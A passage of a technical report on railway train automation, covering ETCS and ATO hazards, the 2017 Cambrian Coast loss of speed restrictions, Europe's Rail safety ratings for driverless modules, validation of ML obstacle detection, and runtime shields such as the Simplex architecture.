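Formal methods can also help check the premises themselves. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements*, a 2010 paper on an ETCS project, describes a tool that brings formal checks of the written requirements into ordinary design software. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies formal methods to track data, using a database from an industrial simulator and rules from the ETCS specifications. Such a check can find data that break a rule, such as a missing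 link between balises, but it cannot find a plausible speed limit that is wrong for the curve without an independent record of the curve. The paper also describes a field demonstration in which a formal model ran live and controlled real trains, responding to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds. Running the model directly removes the risk of errors in translating it into software, but the model still depends on what the trackside equipment reports.

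### Lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has used ETCS since 2011 as a British pilot. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran over it without the temporary speed restrictions that should have applied, though nobody was hurt. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), one of them approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the restriction was 30 km/h. The restriction was there to give people at the crossing enough warning. A train at 80 km/h covers the same distance in less than 40% of the time, which removed most of that warning.

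Network Rail's summary, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, explains that the signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and had not loaded the restrictions. The display screen that staff could use to check the data wrongly showed the restrictions as loaded and ready to send to trains.

The trackside failed to pass on restrictions that the railway had entered. The onboard equipment could not detect the omission, so it supervised the trains to the higher limit it received. This probably falls under UNISIG's definition of a dangerous trackside failure, but it was not a random component failure of the kind that a rate of 10⁻⁹ describes, because the computer would have lost the data every time the same conditions arose.

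According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), a driver discovered the problem and told the signaller that the speed shown in the cab did not account for the restrictions. UNISIG assigns this kind of human check a failure rate of between one in 100 and one in 10. The check worked here, but only after a train had reached the crossing too fast.

On such a day, ATO would have slowed the trains to 30 km/h if the ATO trackside had received the restrictions by a separate route, because the Journey Profile carries the same restrictions as ETCS. If the trackside had copied them from the same signalling computer, they would have been missing from both ATO and ETCS. Railways that add ATO to a line could gain some protection by keeping the two routes separate, although they could not count this protection in the safety case.

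RAIB's chief inspector called the events ["potentially dangerous"](RAIB).

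## What speed and distance supervision does not cover

On the Cambrian line, ETCS failed in its basic function of keeping trains within their speed limits. Even when it works perfectly, it does not protect against many other hazards. ERA's *Automatic driving mode*, an entry in the ETCS glossary, gives the scope of its protection in AD mode as "overspeed and overrun". A train can keep to every speed limit and stop before the end of its movement authority, yet still open its doors over the track, drag a passenger along the platform or hit a person on a level crossing.

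The railways cover these hazards with other onboard equipment, operating rules and the driver. Europe's Rail lists the existing safety barriers in its safety analysis of ATO. The analysis is about driverless trains, but engineers designed the barriers for manually driven ones, so they also protect a train at GoA2. The table combines that list with the duties that the ATO specifications leave to the driver.

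| Hazard | Technical barrier | What provides it | Person who acts as a barrier at GoA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open in motion | Doors stay locked at speed, with release only below 3 km/h | TCMS | None |
| Doors open on the wrong side or beyond the platform | Release of the correct side only | A safe system outside ATO | Driver |
| Doors close on someone | Obstacle detection | Door control unit | Driver or platform staff |
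| Train leaves with a door open | Door-traction interlock | TCMS | Driver |
| Train leaves with someone caught in a closed door | Passenger alarm, if someone uses it | Train's alarm and brake systems | Driver or platform staff |
| Train rolls at a platform | Automatic holding brake; roll-away protection | TCMS and brake control unit; ETCS | Driver |
| Motors pull against the holding brake | Automatic brake release, time limit | TCMS | Driver |
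| Person or obstacle on the track | Fences, level crossing equipment | Infrastructure manager | Driver, track workers, signallers |
| Another train on the track ahead in On Sight mode | Low speed limit | ETCS | Driver |
| Fire | Fire-resistant materials, detection, emergency door opening | Train builder | Driver, rescue services |
| Train exceeds a restriction that only ATO has received | None | – | Driver, if informed |
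| Excessive forces within a freight train | None on every train; some locomotives limit their braking force | Locomotive's own controls | Driver |

Europe's Rail assumes that the barriers are fully independent of ATO. Train builders have to show this independence for the TCMS in particular, because the network that locks the doors at speed also carries ATO's requests to open them.

### Doors on the wrong side or in motion

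On trains with automatic doors, ATO sends the opening command when the train is at a standstill and ATO expects it to stop within the platform's stopping tolerance. The Journey Profile specifies which side to open. The command has no effect unless the doors are released, which ERA leaves to "a safe system" outside ATO.

The TCMS blocks the doors while the train is running and authorises their release once the speed drops below 3 km/h. A train braking at 0.5 m/s² then travels another 0.7 m before it stops.

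However, the side of the train the platform is on cannot be determined from its speed, and none of the existing barriers that Europe's Rail lists explicitly checks that there is a platform outside the doors. One of its proposals is for the train protection system to check the train's alignment with the platform, keep any doors beyond the platform shut and have passengers directed to another carriage.

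At GoA2 the driver can make this check, but ATO may not help much. On trains with manual door control, ATO prompts the driver to open the left or right doors. The prompt comes from the Journey Profile, so if the profile gives the wrong side, the prompt will be wrong too, and the driver has to look for the platform before pressing the button. On trains with automatic opening, the driver's door commands override ATO's, but a driver who sees the wrong doors opening is too late to keep them closed. The independent release therefore matters more on these trains.

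Under ERA's specification, the driver has to align a train that stops outside the tolerance. The ERTMS Users Group wants ATO to do this at every grade above GoA1 by moving the train slowly forward, or back after a small overrun, with the doors locked. After a larger overrun, the train would have to wait for the driver.

### Departure with someone caught in the doors

ATO sends the command to close automatic doors when the remaining stop time equals the time the doors need to close, whether or not people are still boarding. Suppose the timetable allows a 60-second stop, the minimum is 30 seconds and the doors need 8 seconds to close. ATO sends the command 52 seconds after the train stops if the train is on time, but may send it after only 22 seconds if the train is late.

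Door sensors provide the first protection. If a door meets an obstacle, European rules require it to stop and either stay free for a limited time or reopen. The second protection is the door-traction interlock, in which the TCMS blocks power to the motors until every door is closed and locked. ERA also requires the doors to be closed before ATO engages. A faulty ATO unit could engage with a door open, but the interlock would still block power to the motors.

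Both protections can miss a bag strap or coat edge too thin to keep the door from locking. The TCMS then allows the train to leave, so the main protection is the driver's check along the platform before engaging ATO. On a long or curved platform, the driver may need cameras or platform staff for this check.

At GoA2 the driver has to engage ATO, so the timer that closes the doors does not also start the train. At GoA4, under the ERTMS Users Group's requirements, the train would start by itself once the technical conditions were met.

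If the driver misses someone, a passenger may still use the emergency alarm. ERA gives this alarm as an example of an onboard safety system whose brake command takes precedence over ATO.

### Rolling at the platform

The door-traction interlock cannot hold a train on a slope, because a train can roll without power. ATO therefore requests the holding brake when the train stops, and adds the main train brake if the holding brake is too weak. On trains that can't report whether the holding brake is on, ATO treats the brake as applied as soon as it has sent the request.

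The train does not depend on that assumption. According to Europe's Rail, the TCMS or the train protection system applies the holding brake at standstill, and the brake control unit does the same when it detects zero speed.

ETCS adds roll-away protection, which brakes the train if it moves in a direction that conflicts with the driver's direction controller. It acts after a distance set in the national values, 2 m by default. On a slope of 10 in 1,000 with no brakes on, a train takes about 6.5 seconds to roll 2 m, if friction is ignored. By then it is moving at 2 km/h and has rolled further than the width of a typical door.

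ETCS stops movement in both directions only when the direction controller is in neutral. When the controller is in forward, which ERA requires for engaging ATO, a forward roll is permitted movement, so ETCS reacts only if the train reaches a speed or distance limit. During a stop on a downhill platform, passengers therefore depend on the holding brake unless the driver moves the controller to neutral.

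### Pulling against the holding brake

At an ordinary start, ATO requests power while the holding brake is still on, and the TCMS releases the brake once the motors pull hard enough to keep the train from rolling back. The motors therefore work against the brake for a moment, and a faulty ATO unit could prolong this.

The TCMS limits how long the train can apply power against the holding brake. Europe's Rail gives example limits of 85 seconds for passenger trains and 40 seconds for freight trains. The brakes heat up only when the train moves, so the danger is moving with the brake partly on. A brake dragging with a force of 50 kN, enough to hold a 400-tonne train on a slope of 12.5 in 1,000, generates as much heat every 8 km as stopping that train from 160 km/h.

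Overheated brakes could start a fire or leave the train unable to stop as quickly as ETCS assumes. Detectors for hot axle bearings may reveal the problem, and a driver might notice that the train is accelerating sluggishly. Automatic emergency braking when the service brake performs badly is still under discussion, and Europe's Rail notes that it may not help if the cause is overheating.

### People and obstacles on the track

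ETCS has no sensors that look at the track. A movement authority shows that the signalling system has reserved the route for the train, but a fallen tree or a person on the line does not affect the authority.

The main protection is keeping people away from trains, through fences, level crossings, safety lines on platforms and rules for track workers. Staff block the track before anyone works on it, and workers must agree their presence with the control centre. Most of these measures depend on people following a procedure.

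At GoA2 the driver watches the line, sounds the horn and can brake, but this helps less at high speed. Suppose a driver sees an obstacle 400 m ahead and takes 2 seconds to react, and the emergency brakes take effect 1.1 seconds later, slowing the train at 1.0 m/s². From 160 km/h, the train hits the obstacle at about 137 km/h. From 40 km/h, it stops within 100 m. The driver is therefore an effective barrier in stations and yards but a weak one at line speed, where the horn may do more good than the brake.

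The ERTMS Users Group allows ATO to stay engaged over protected level crossings. If ETCS announces a crossing as unprotected, for example because its barriers have failed, the group requires ATO to disengage. The driver must then judge whether the road is clear.

### On Sight mode

A train sometimes has to enter a track that may be occupied, for instance to join another train at a platform or to pass a section where train detection has failed. In On Sight mode, which ETCS provides for this, it still supervises a speed limit, 30 km/h by default, and the end of the movement authority. But the authority may extend past a standing train, so the driver is responsible for avoiding a collision. ERA's *On Sight (OS)*, part of the handbook for ETCS drivers, requires the driver to acknowledge the mode and proceed with caution.

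The low speed limit reduces the damage but does not guarantee a stop. With the same 3.1 seconds for reaction and brake delay, and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train needs about 75 m to stop from 30 km/h. If fog cuts the driver's view to 40 m, the train should run no faster than about 20 km/h. ETCS cannot measure visibility, so it would still allow 30 km/h.

ATO may not drive in On Sight mode at GoA2. *Automatic Driving (AD)*, in the same ERA handbook, allows automatic driving only if ETCS is in AD mode or full supervision. When ETCS changes to On Sight, it leaves AD mode and ATO stops driving the train.

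### Fire and evacuation

The train builder provides most of the technical fire protection. Europe's Rail lists measures from the EN 45545 standards, such as hard-to-ignite materials, limits on smoke and toxic gases, fire detection and containment. EN 50553 covers whether a burning train can keep running until it reaches a place where people can get out.

Stopping at once can be the wrong response to a fire, particularly in a tunnel. When a passenger uses the alarm, the driver has 10 seconds to acknowledge it before the train brakes. Even if the train brakes, the driver can override the brake or restart the train, then stop at a station or rescue point. The ERTMS Users Group's requirement that ATO be able to connect to fire and smoke detectors applies only to GoA3 and GoA4, so ATO need not react to a fire at GoA2. If ATO fails during the emergency, the driver can continue manually under ETCS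 protection.

Each passenger door has an emergency handle that works below 10 km/h. It lets people escape if nobody releases the doors, but it also lets them step out in front of a train on the neighbouring track. The driver has to ask the signaller to stop other trains, and has to tell passengers which way to go. Fixed escape points and rescue services are also part of the protection, and the infrastructure manager must plan them before any fire happens.

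### Speed restrictions that only ATO receives

The Journey Profile can carry operational speed restrictions that ETCS does not enforce. ATO treats them as upper limits when it plans the train's speed, just like the restrictions it shares with ETCS.

An example from ERA shows why these restrictions may matter for safety. When a train skips a station and has to pass the platform at a special speed, the ATO trackside can send that speed in an updated Journey Profile. If the line limit is 160 km/h and ATO ignores a special limit of 100 km/h, the train passes the people on the platform at 160 km/h. ETCS does not intervene because it supervises only the 160 km/h limit.

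ATO can also miss the restriction without any fault in the driving software. During a radio failure, ATO can continue on its stored profile, so it does not receive a restriction that the control centre issues in the meantime. If the update refers to a Segment Profile that the train does not yet have, ATO may keep using the old Journey Profile until the missing data arrive. The train acknowledges an updated profile, which helps the control centre detect a communication failure but does not prove that ATO will apply the restriction.

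Even when everything works, ATO enforces the restriction less cautiously than ETCS would, because it applies the restriction from the estimated front of the train, without an allowance for position error. If the train is 55 m further on than estimated and is braking at 0.5 m/s² for an 80 km/h restriction, it enters the restricted stretch at about 84 km/h. This excess would rarely be dangerous, but it shows that ATO uses such a limit as a driving target.

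The driver can enforce the restriction only if they know about it. ERA's list of information that ATO displays to the driver includes no speed restrictions. While ATO drives, the driver sees items such as the distance to the next stop and the expected arrival time. In manual driving, ATO can display an advised speed that takes the restrictions into account, but this display disappears if ATO fails. The driver then needs a written notice, a trackside board or a message from the signaller.

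A railway can enter a restriction that protects people into ETCS in two ways. It can enter a restriction at a fixed place as a temporary speed restriction. If the restriction applies to a single train for its whole journey, for example because of a defective wagon, the railway can enter a lower maximum speed in the train data. Both methods require more care than an entry in the Journey Profile, and a train operator cannot add a trackside restriction to ETCS on its own. This is probably why the specification offers the Journey Profile as a simpler route for restrictions that concern comfort, noise or punctuality.

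### Forces within freight trains

A freight train can derail while braking, below the speed limit and far from the end of its movement authority, because of the forces between its vehicles. Heavy braking by the locomotive alone can push a light wagon off the rails in a tight curve or on points. Pulling against brakes that are still on can break a coupling.

ETCS calculates how soon the train can stop, but not the forces between its wagons. Its emergency braking can increase those forces, because on a train with ordinary air brakes the front wagons brake first and those behind run into them. An ATO error that causes an emergency stop may therefore damage a long freight train but only delay a passenger train.

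ERA's limits for the dynamic brake, which uses the locomotive's motors as generators, apply to the total braking force of the locomotives:

| Speed V | Maximum dynamic braking force |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 km/h | 150 kN |
| 30 to 60 km/h | 40 kN + 3.67 kN × V, with V in km/h |
| Above 60 km/h | 260 kN |

The formula gives about 205 kN at 45 km/h. The limit is lower at low speeds, probably because trains pass through tight curves and diverging points slowly. On level track, a force of 260 kN would slow the 1,274-tonne train in the ARCC tests at only 0.2 m/s², so ATO has to use the wagon brakes to stop it faster.

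Before ATO applies power again, it has to wait for the wagon brakes to release. ERA's waiting times depend on the type of brake and on how the train releases it:

| Train | Air brake, released with a high-pressure surge | Air brake, ordinary release | Electrically controlled air brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 25 s | 40 s | 15 s |
| Freight, fast-acting brake | 25 s | 60 s | 20 s |
| Freight, slow-acting brake | 75 s | 120 s | 20 s |

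If the train does not report how it released the brakes, ATO should assume the longest release time for that type of train. Waiting delays the train and uses more energy. At 60 km/h, a freight train covers 2 km in 120 seconds, and on an uphill stretch it would lose much of its speed in that time. Suppliers therefore have a reason to make ATO apply power early, which would not trigger an ETCS intervention or delay the train unless a coupling broke.

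ERA also advises that a locomotive with wagons should not use its own air brake until the train has stopped, except for stops where the couplings should be slack. A locomotive with wagons may rely on the dynamic brake alone only above a certain speed, which depends on the train.

Most of this is driver craftsmanship and therefore only advice. However, ATO must take account of areas where the Segment Profile sets a lower limit on the dynamic brake. This rule applies only to ATO, which has no safety rating and may itself be at fault. Some trains have the data to manage the dynamic brake limits themselves, which provides a check outside ATO, but the specification does not require every train to do so.

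The safety and design teams at Europe's Rail disagreed about what should count as a barrier against excessive traction force. The safety team proposed the traction controls. The design team answered that train protection can only cut traction, and that ATO can adapt its driving to information about the freight, such as whether the wagons carry steel or liquids. The safety team replied that this information does not help if ATO fails and requests too much power. It asked whether a system such as the TCMS could detect excessive traction and have the power cut.

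The safety team is right about the freight information, which only makes a working ATO unit drive better. One proposal is for the TCMS to limit how much harder the rear locomotives push than the front ones pull wherever the train passes through curves or diverging points. This limit would still apply when ATO is faulty. UNISIG and the ERTMS Users Group were to study the idea before anyone submitted a formal change request.

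Until such a limit exists, the driver is the main safeguard. The test drivers who stepped in during the ARCC tests were expecting problems. A driver in ordinary service can watch the braking force on the display but may not feel what is happening several hundred metres back. Too high a force can do damage within seconds.

### The driver's remaining tasks

At GoA2 the driver no longer has to choose a speed or judge a normal stop. The remaining tasks are mostly checks, such as those at the doors and before departure, and responses to unusual events, such as a fire or a failed level crossing.

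ERA leaves it to ETCS, other systems or the driver, depending on the equipment, to respond to special track conditions, such as a place where the train must lower its current collector. Sand used to improve grip can disturb points and the track circuits that detect trains. French rules limit its use to what is strictly necessary.

This work is harder to sustain than driving, because the driver may watch for hours without having to act. Trains have a driver activity control, which brakes if the driver stops responding. It can detect that someone in the cab is responding, but not that they are watching the track. ERA states that ATO is not responsible for checking it and leaves this to another system. Europe's Rail identifies running at GoA2 with this device off as a hazard, and proposes that the TCMS check that it is on.

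## Whether the driving function can stay unrated without a driver

At GoA2, the driver guards against most of the hazards that ETCS does not supervise. GoA3 and GoA4 have no driver, yet the designers of driverless ATO assume that the driving function can stay at basic integrity. Europe's Rail examined this assumption in its safety analysis of ATO, whose current version dates from December 2025. Engineers from suppliers such as Hitachi, Siemens and Alstom worked on the analysis with the German, Swiss and French railways and could not confirm the assumption. By their figures, half of the functions in the driving module need a safety rating unless the design changes.

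### Four onboard modules

The driverless design divides the driver's work among four modules on the train:

- The driving module is the GoA2 driving function, developed further.
- The processing module reacts to incidents in place of the driver and attendant. It sounds the horn, monitors doors and alarms, and decides how the train should respond.
- The repository obtains the Journey Profile, track data and train data, and shares them with the other modules.
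- The perception module watches the track and the train's surroundings with sensors.

ETCS supervises speed and distance as before. The safety analysis covers the first three modules, and a separate team analyses perception.

### From a failure to a tolerable rate

For each output of each function, the team considered five kinds of failure: the function acts when it should not, fails to act, acts too early, acts too late, or gives a wrong result. It traced each failure from the function to the module and then to the whole train, and classified the severity of the accident that could follow. That severity sets a starting rate.

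| Severity | Consequences | Starting rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ |
| Critical | Very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ |
| Marginal | Injuries but no deaths | 10⁻⁶ |
| Insignificant | Possible minor injury | 10⁻⁵ |

European law prescribes the first two rates for technical failures that could lead directly to such accidents. The team added the other two.

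The starting rate assumes that nothing stands between the failure and the accident. If independent barriers do, the function may fail more often. In essence,

final rate = starting rate / P

where P is the probability that the barriers fail to prevent the accident. The team estimates P differently for each kind of barrier. For a technical barrier, it uses the barrier's own failure rate and the time between inspections. For a human barrier, it considers the task, the working conditions and the level of stress. A physical barrier is a condition without which the accident cannot happen, such as a slope on which an unbraked train could roll.

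Suppose a door interlock fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the operator tests it every 1,000 hours. A hidden fault then lasts 500 hours on average, so the interlock is out of action 0.05% of the time, and the driving module can be allowed to fail 2,000 times as often as the starting rate. With a test only every 10,000 hours, the factor drops to 200. How reliable the driving software must be therefore depends partly on how well the operator maintains the rest of the train.

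European rules also let engineers accept a risk without such an estimate if an established code of practice controls it, or if a comparable system already runs safely. The team judged the operation and surroundings of driverless metros too different from those of a main line, and used no reference system.

### One function worked through

The function that regulates traction and braking shows how the method works:

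1. The output is a request for traction, and the failure is a request for too much.
2. The driving module passes the wrong request to the train, which then goes too fast or pulls too hard.
3. A passenger train could derail. This is a catastrophic accident, so the starting rate is 10⁻⁹.
4. The ETCS specification serves as the code of practice for excessive speed. The team treats ETCS as complete protection against it, provided that the data entered into ETCS are correct.
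5. ETCS does not limit the pulling force, and the same function could also move the train while passengers are boarding. Against movement at a platform, the team lists the door-traction interlock, the automatic holding brake and ETCS roll-away protection. Against excessive force, it has only proposals.
6. The final rate is 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to SIL 2.

The function is therefore allowed to fail 100 times as often as the starting rate. Europe's Rail keeps the breakdown of this factor in a separate hazard log. For basic integrity to be enough, the allowed rate would have to rise to 10⁻⁵, so another barrier would have to stop 99 of every 100 failures that get past the existing ones.

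### Ratings of the driving module

The table gives the final rates for all 14 functions that Europe's Rail lists for the driving module. The right-hand column converts them using the earlier SIL scale.

| Function | Tolerable failures per hour | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
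| Determine the module's state, such as engaged or not | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check the conditions for departure | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Calculate the operational speed | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Keep to the timetable and save energy | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Adapt to slippery rails | 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity |
| Check the service brake's performance | 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity |
| Control the power when starting | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic integrity |
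| Stop at the intended place | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic integrity |
| Acquire data about the train | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic integrity |
| Determine the highest speed that avoids an ETCS intervention | No impact | None |
| Detect the final stopping point | No impact | None |

The result for the highest permitted speed supports the two-layer design, because ETCS fully covers errors in this calculation.

Door opening has the strictest rate, probably because it gets no credit for the existing barriers, which do not check for a platform outside the doors. At basic integrity, the fleet in the earlier example could have 200 door-opening failures a year. Many would hurt nobody, but opening the doors of a crowded train on the wrong side could kill several people. The team also identified the hazard of doors closing on boarding passengers, but the list contains no rate for door closing.

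Some of the lenient ratings are questionable. For slippery rails, the team counts ETCS as a barrier. ETCS is independent of the software, but the emergency brake it relies on needs the same grip as the service brake.

The rating for acquiring train data is also hard to reconcile with the rating for the doors. The team assumes that no safety-relevant function outside the driving module uses these data, directly or indirectly. But the door function is inside the module, and the team gives it a rate of 10⁻⁹ while listing wrong data as a possible cause of doors opening away from a platform. A SIL 4 door function would need either equally reliable data or its own check on them.

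### Ratings of the other two modules

The processing module and the repository also need safety ratings, as the designers expected for the processing module. The table shows most of their functions.

| Rating | Processing module | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | Choose which unit leads a coupled train; monitor system status; emulate the driver's actions | Acquire Segment Profiles; match the data to the route |
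| SIL 3 | Switch off the driver activity control; prevent sanding | – |
| SIL 2 | Evaluate the reaction to an incident; monitor the doors and platform gap; start coupling | Report incidents |
| SIL 1 | Sound the horn; manage orders from the control centre | Acquire Journey Profiles and train data |
| Basic integrity | Monitor fire and passenger alarms; determine the running direction | – |

Segment Profiles have no safety rating at GoA2, but on a driverless train the repository may fail to supply them correctly at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The infrastructure manager would presumably have to prepare the data to a similar standard, since even reliable software cannot correct a platform entered on the wrong side of the track.

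Four functions of the processing module have no rate in the list. One of them chooses the "reflexive" reactions to incidents, which the module does not evaluate first. The team said that to complete this part, it needed more detail on how the module should react to dangerous situations.

### The case for an unrated driving module

The designers want one driving module that works at every grade of automation. A railway could then start with GoA2 and add the processing and perception modules later, and a train could change grade along its route without changing its driving equipment. If the module needed SIL 4 for driverless running, suppliers would have to develop the GoA2 product to that level too or maintain two versions. The safety team accepts that the rating greatly affects development time and cost, and treats basic integrity as a condition the solution should meet.

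The rates are also provisional because the designers had not yet confirmed all the barriers, and the team expects that their feedback could make some rates more lenient. The ERTMS Users Group also requires ATO at every grade to leave safety duties to other systems, so a high rate for a driving function may mean that another system still has to take over a duty.

The designers have already been warned about the gaps, however. The earlier research project X2Rail-4 identified hazards in version 0.3.0 of the specification, including some in the driving module. According to Europe's Rail, the safety engineers did little more than hand over the list, and some of the problems were still unresolved in version 1.0.0. The designers' own review, *ATO GoA3/4 Specifications review documentation* (Europe's Rail, 2024), also called for better definitions of the interaction with train protection, door management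 and the exported constraints.

### Three remedies

Europe's Rail proposes three ways to keep the driving module at basic integrity, which designers can combine.

Documenting existing barriers may show that some trains already have protection the analysis missed. For example, if the safe system that releases the doors at GoA2 reliably checks the side and position of the platform, it could remove most of the safety burden on the door function without new equipment. However, an interoperable specification can rely on such a barrier only if every driverless train must have it.

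One option is to add new barriers, such as the platform alignment check and the traction monitoring described earlier. For door opening to need only basic integrity, the alignment check would have to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A SIL 4 system could probably achieve this, but ETCS would then need reliable platform data and a change to its specification, and train builders would have to modify each TCMS.

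The processing module could supervise the driving module. It already needs SIL 4 for some functions, so adding a few checks there may cost less than developing the whole driving module to that level. The processing module would need to be able to block dangerous commands and have its own reliable information. If both modules took the platform's position from the same wrong Segment Profile, the processing module would approve opening the wrong doors. On a GoA2 train, the driver could continue to check which doors to open.

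Blocking dangerous commands does not help when the safe action is to keep driving, as it may be when a train catches fire in a tunnel. If the driving module fails to request power, no interlock can make the train move. At GoA2 the driver takes over. For operation without a driver, the safety team asks whether the driving module should become safety-relevant for this case, or whether the processing module should take over traction after a fire alarm.

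The Italian infrastructure manager RFI and the Polytechnic University of Bari have built a different supervisor. *A Step Toward Safe Unattended Train Operations* (Mezzina, Amendola and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit board called Vital Control, which regularly checks that the ATO unit and a remote operator are responding. It applies the emergency brake if ATO reports a failure or the operator does not answer in time. When ETCS is switched off, it also enforces a speed limit of 30 km/h.

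The team tested the board in 36 simulated scenarios, 23 of them hazardous. The board applied the emergency brake in 15 of the 23, and in the other eight the train was already standing still. The slowest emergency braking took 540 milliseconds, including 450 for the air to leave the brake pipe. Mezzina and colleagues call this almost twice as fast as ETCS, but they compare a laboratory measurement with the one-second maximum in the ETCS specification, not with a measured ETCS response time.

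Vital Control would not solve the door problem, because an ATO unit can answer every message on time and still open the wrong doors. The board also lets a remote operator switch ETCS off and on. This helps recover a stranded train, but it gives a new system control over the protection that the rest of the safety argument depends on.

### Limits of the safety analysis

Europe's Rail started from the functions in the specification and asked how each could fail. This method cannot reveal hazards that arise when every function works, such as passengers leaving a train that has correctly stopped between stations. To find those, engineers have to start from the operation of the railway and work downwards, which the team left to another group. The team also excluded remote driving and deliberate attacks, and lacked details on coupling and emergency communication with passengers.

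The team assumes that driverless trains may run in On Sight mode, in which ATO may not drive at GoA2. On an unattended train, the perception and processing modules would then have to look out for other trains.

The December 2025 version includes ERA's proposed next steps, which are to combine the hazards, assumptions and ratings from the separate analyses into one hazard log, then go through European railway law clause by clause to see what driverless operation requires. The safety team analysed version 1.0.0 of the design, but Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) uses version 1.1.0 for demonstrations and fills that version's gaps with interim solutions. The safety engineers plan to check each new version for changes that affect their results.

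The Dutch stabling trial described earlier used a prototype of this design but carried no passengers, so it could provide little evidence about the hazard with the strictest rating. If the three remedies are not enough, another 2026 project could make it easier to rate parts of the software. Europe's Rail's *ATO Onboard and Remote Supervision Control strict formal model* (2026) models ATO for freight trains in SCADE, a development tool for safety-critical software, following the current railway software standard. Such a model makes it easier to show that the code matches the specification, but if the specification omits a platform check, the code will omit it too.

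### Obstacle detection and the ETCS rating

If the perception module misses a person on the track, ETCS cannot make up for the error, because its 10⁻⁹ rate covers only speed and distance limits. A reliable processing module cannot do so either, because it reacts only to what the perception module detects. Europe's Rail therefore considers detection and reaction difficult to separate in a safety analysis.

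Connecting a perception system to ETCS does not give that system ETCS's safety rating. *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (Thibault, Mostacchi et al., 2026) describes a French design for driverless trips of up to 10 km between depots and stations. Cameras read the lineside signals, a converter turns the readings into movement authorities, and the ETCS braking calculation enforces them. If the camera system reads a red signal as green, ETCS will enforce the wrong movement authority.

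In ETCS level 1, the trackside equipment that translates signals has a target of 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. If a train meets one red signal an hour, a camera system would have to misread fewer than one red signal in a billion to match that rate. Testers would need about 4.5 billion independent readings without an error to show this with 95% confidence. A railway could justify a looser target for empty trains at the design's maximum of 60 km/h, since the trackside rate is only a reference. Thibault and colleagues exclude collisions with obstacles and at level crossings from their scope, so their design leaves open how to rate obstacle detection.

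Most engineers expect obstacle detection to use machine learning, in which software learns to recognise objects from examples. safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on driverless trains, assumes that no other current method can do the job. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, likewise describe learned components as typical of driverless designs. But the railway standards forbid AI-based software above SIL 1, according to Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska (around 2022). In 2025, safe.trAIn still found no railway safety standard for AI-based perception.

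The required performance may be lower than SIL 4 implies. Suppose a person or object that the train could avoid appears on the track once in 10,000 hours. If the railway tolerates one fatal collision in ten million hours, the detector can miss one in 1,000. UNISIG assumes about the same error rate for a simple, trained human action. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* also uses human ability as the minimum for sensors. About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

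It is difficult to find encounters that represent everything the train will meet. A thousand camera images of the same person count as one encounter, and the detector may fail every time in some rare situation. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which concerns a planned driverless light railway in Berlin, warns that overall statistics can hide such cases. If one encounter in 2,000 involves a person lying between the rails, a detector that misses all of these people but finds everyone else has a miss rate of 0.05%, so it still meets the target of one in 1,000. Europe's Rail's *Complete Data Annotation* (2025) identifies the shortage of representative and standardised data as an obstacle to training and testing perception systems.

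Detection range matters as much as accuracy. Under the earlier braking assumptions, and with a detector that reacts in half a second, a train at 160 km/h has to detect a person about 1,060 m away to stop in time. At 60 km/h, 166 m is enough, so slow trips between depots and stations are a more realistic start for unattended operation than the open main line.

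## How runtime shields for learned controllers work

Researchers use machine learning to drive trains as well as to detect obstacles. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Over many attempts it learns which actions bring the most reward. A train-driving agent can learn when to accelerate, coast and brake, and may find ways of saving energy that no programmer thought of, but nothing in the method keeps it from speeding. During training it tries dangerous actions because it has not yet learned to avoid them. Developers can test the trained agent in many situations but usually cannot prove that it is safe in all of them.

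A runtime shield checks an agent's actions while the agent runs, without changing the agent. The three best-known designs differ in what they check and how they handle an unsafe action.

| Design | Inputs | Decision rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | Current state, complex controller's command | Can the simple, trusted controller still recover from here? | The complex controller's command or the trusted controller's |
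| Shielding for reinforcement learning | Observed state and, in one version, the agent's chosen action | Does the action lead to a state from which safety is still certain? | A list of allowed actions, or one action that may replace the agent's |
| Control barrier function | Current state, requested action | Does a measure of safety fall too quickly? | The allowed action closest to the request |

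### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. Operators who needed high reliability ran the same program on several computers and used the majority output. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) points out that this makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

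Simplex lets two different controllers work side by side. The best-known account is Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in slides of the same title. The high-performance controller can be as complicated as its designers like and can even include neural networks. The high-assurance controller uses well-understood methods, a minimal operating system and proven hardware. A decision module monitors the system and switches control to the high-assurance controller when necessary. The ETCS emergency brake can be seen as a fallback controller of this kind.

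The handover must come early enough for the trusted controller to keep the system out of forbidden states. Foo compares a late handover to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall. The designers therefore look for a recovery region, a smaller set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system within its limits and bring it back to normal. The decision module switches to the trusted controller at the edge of this region.

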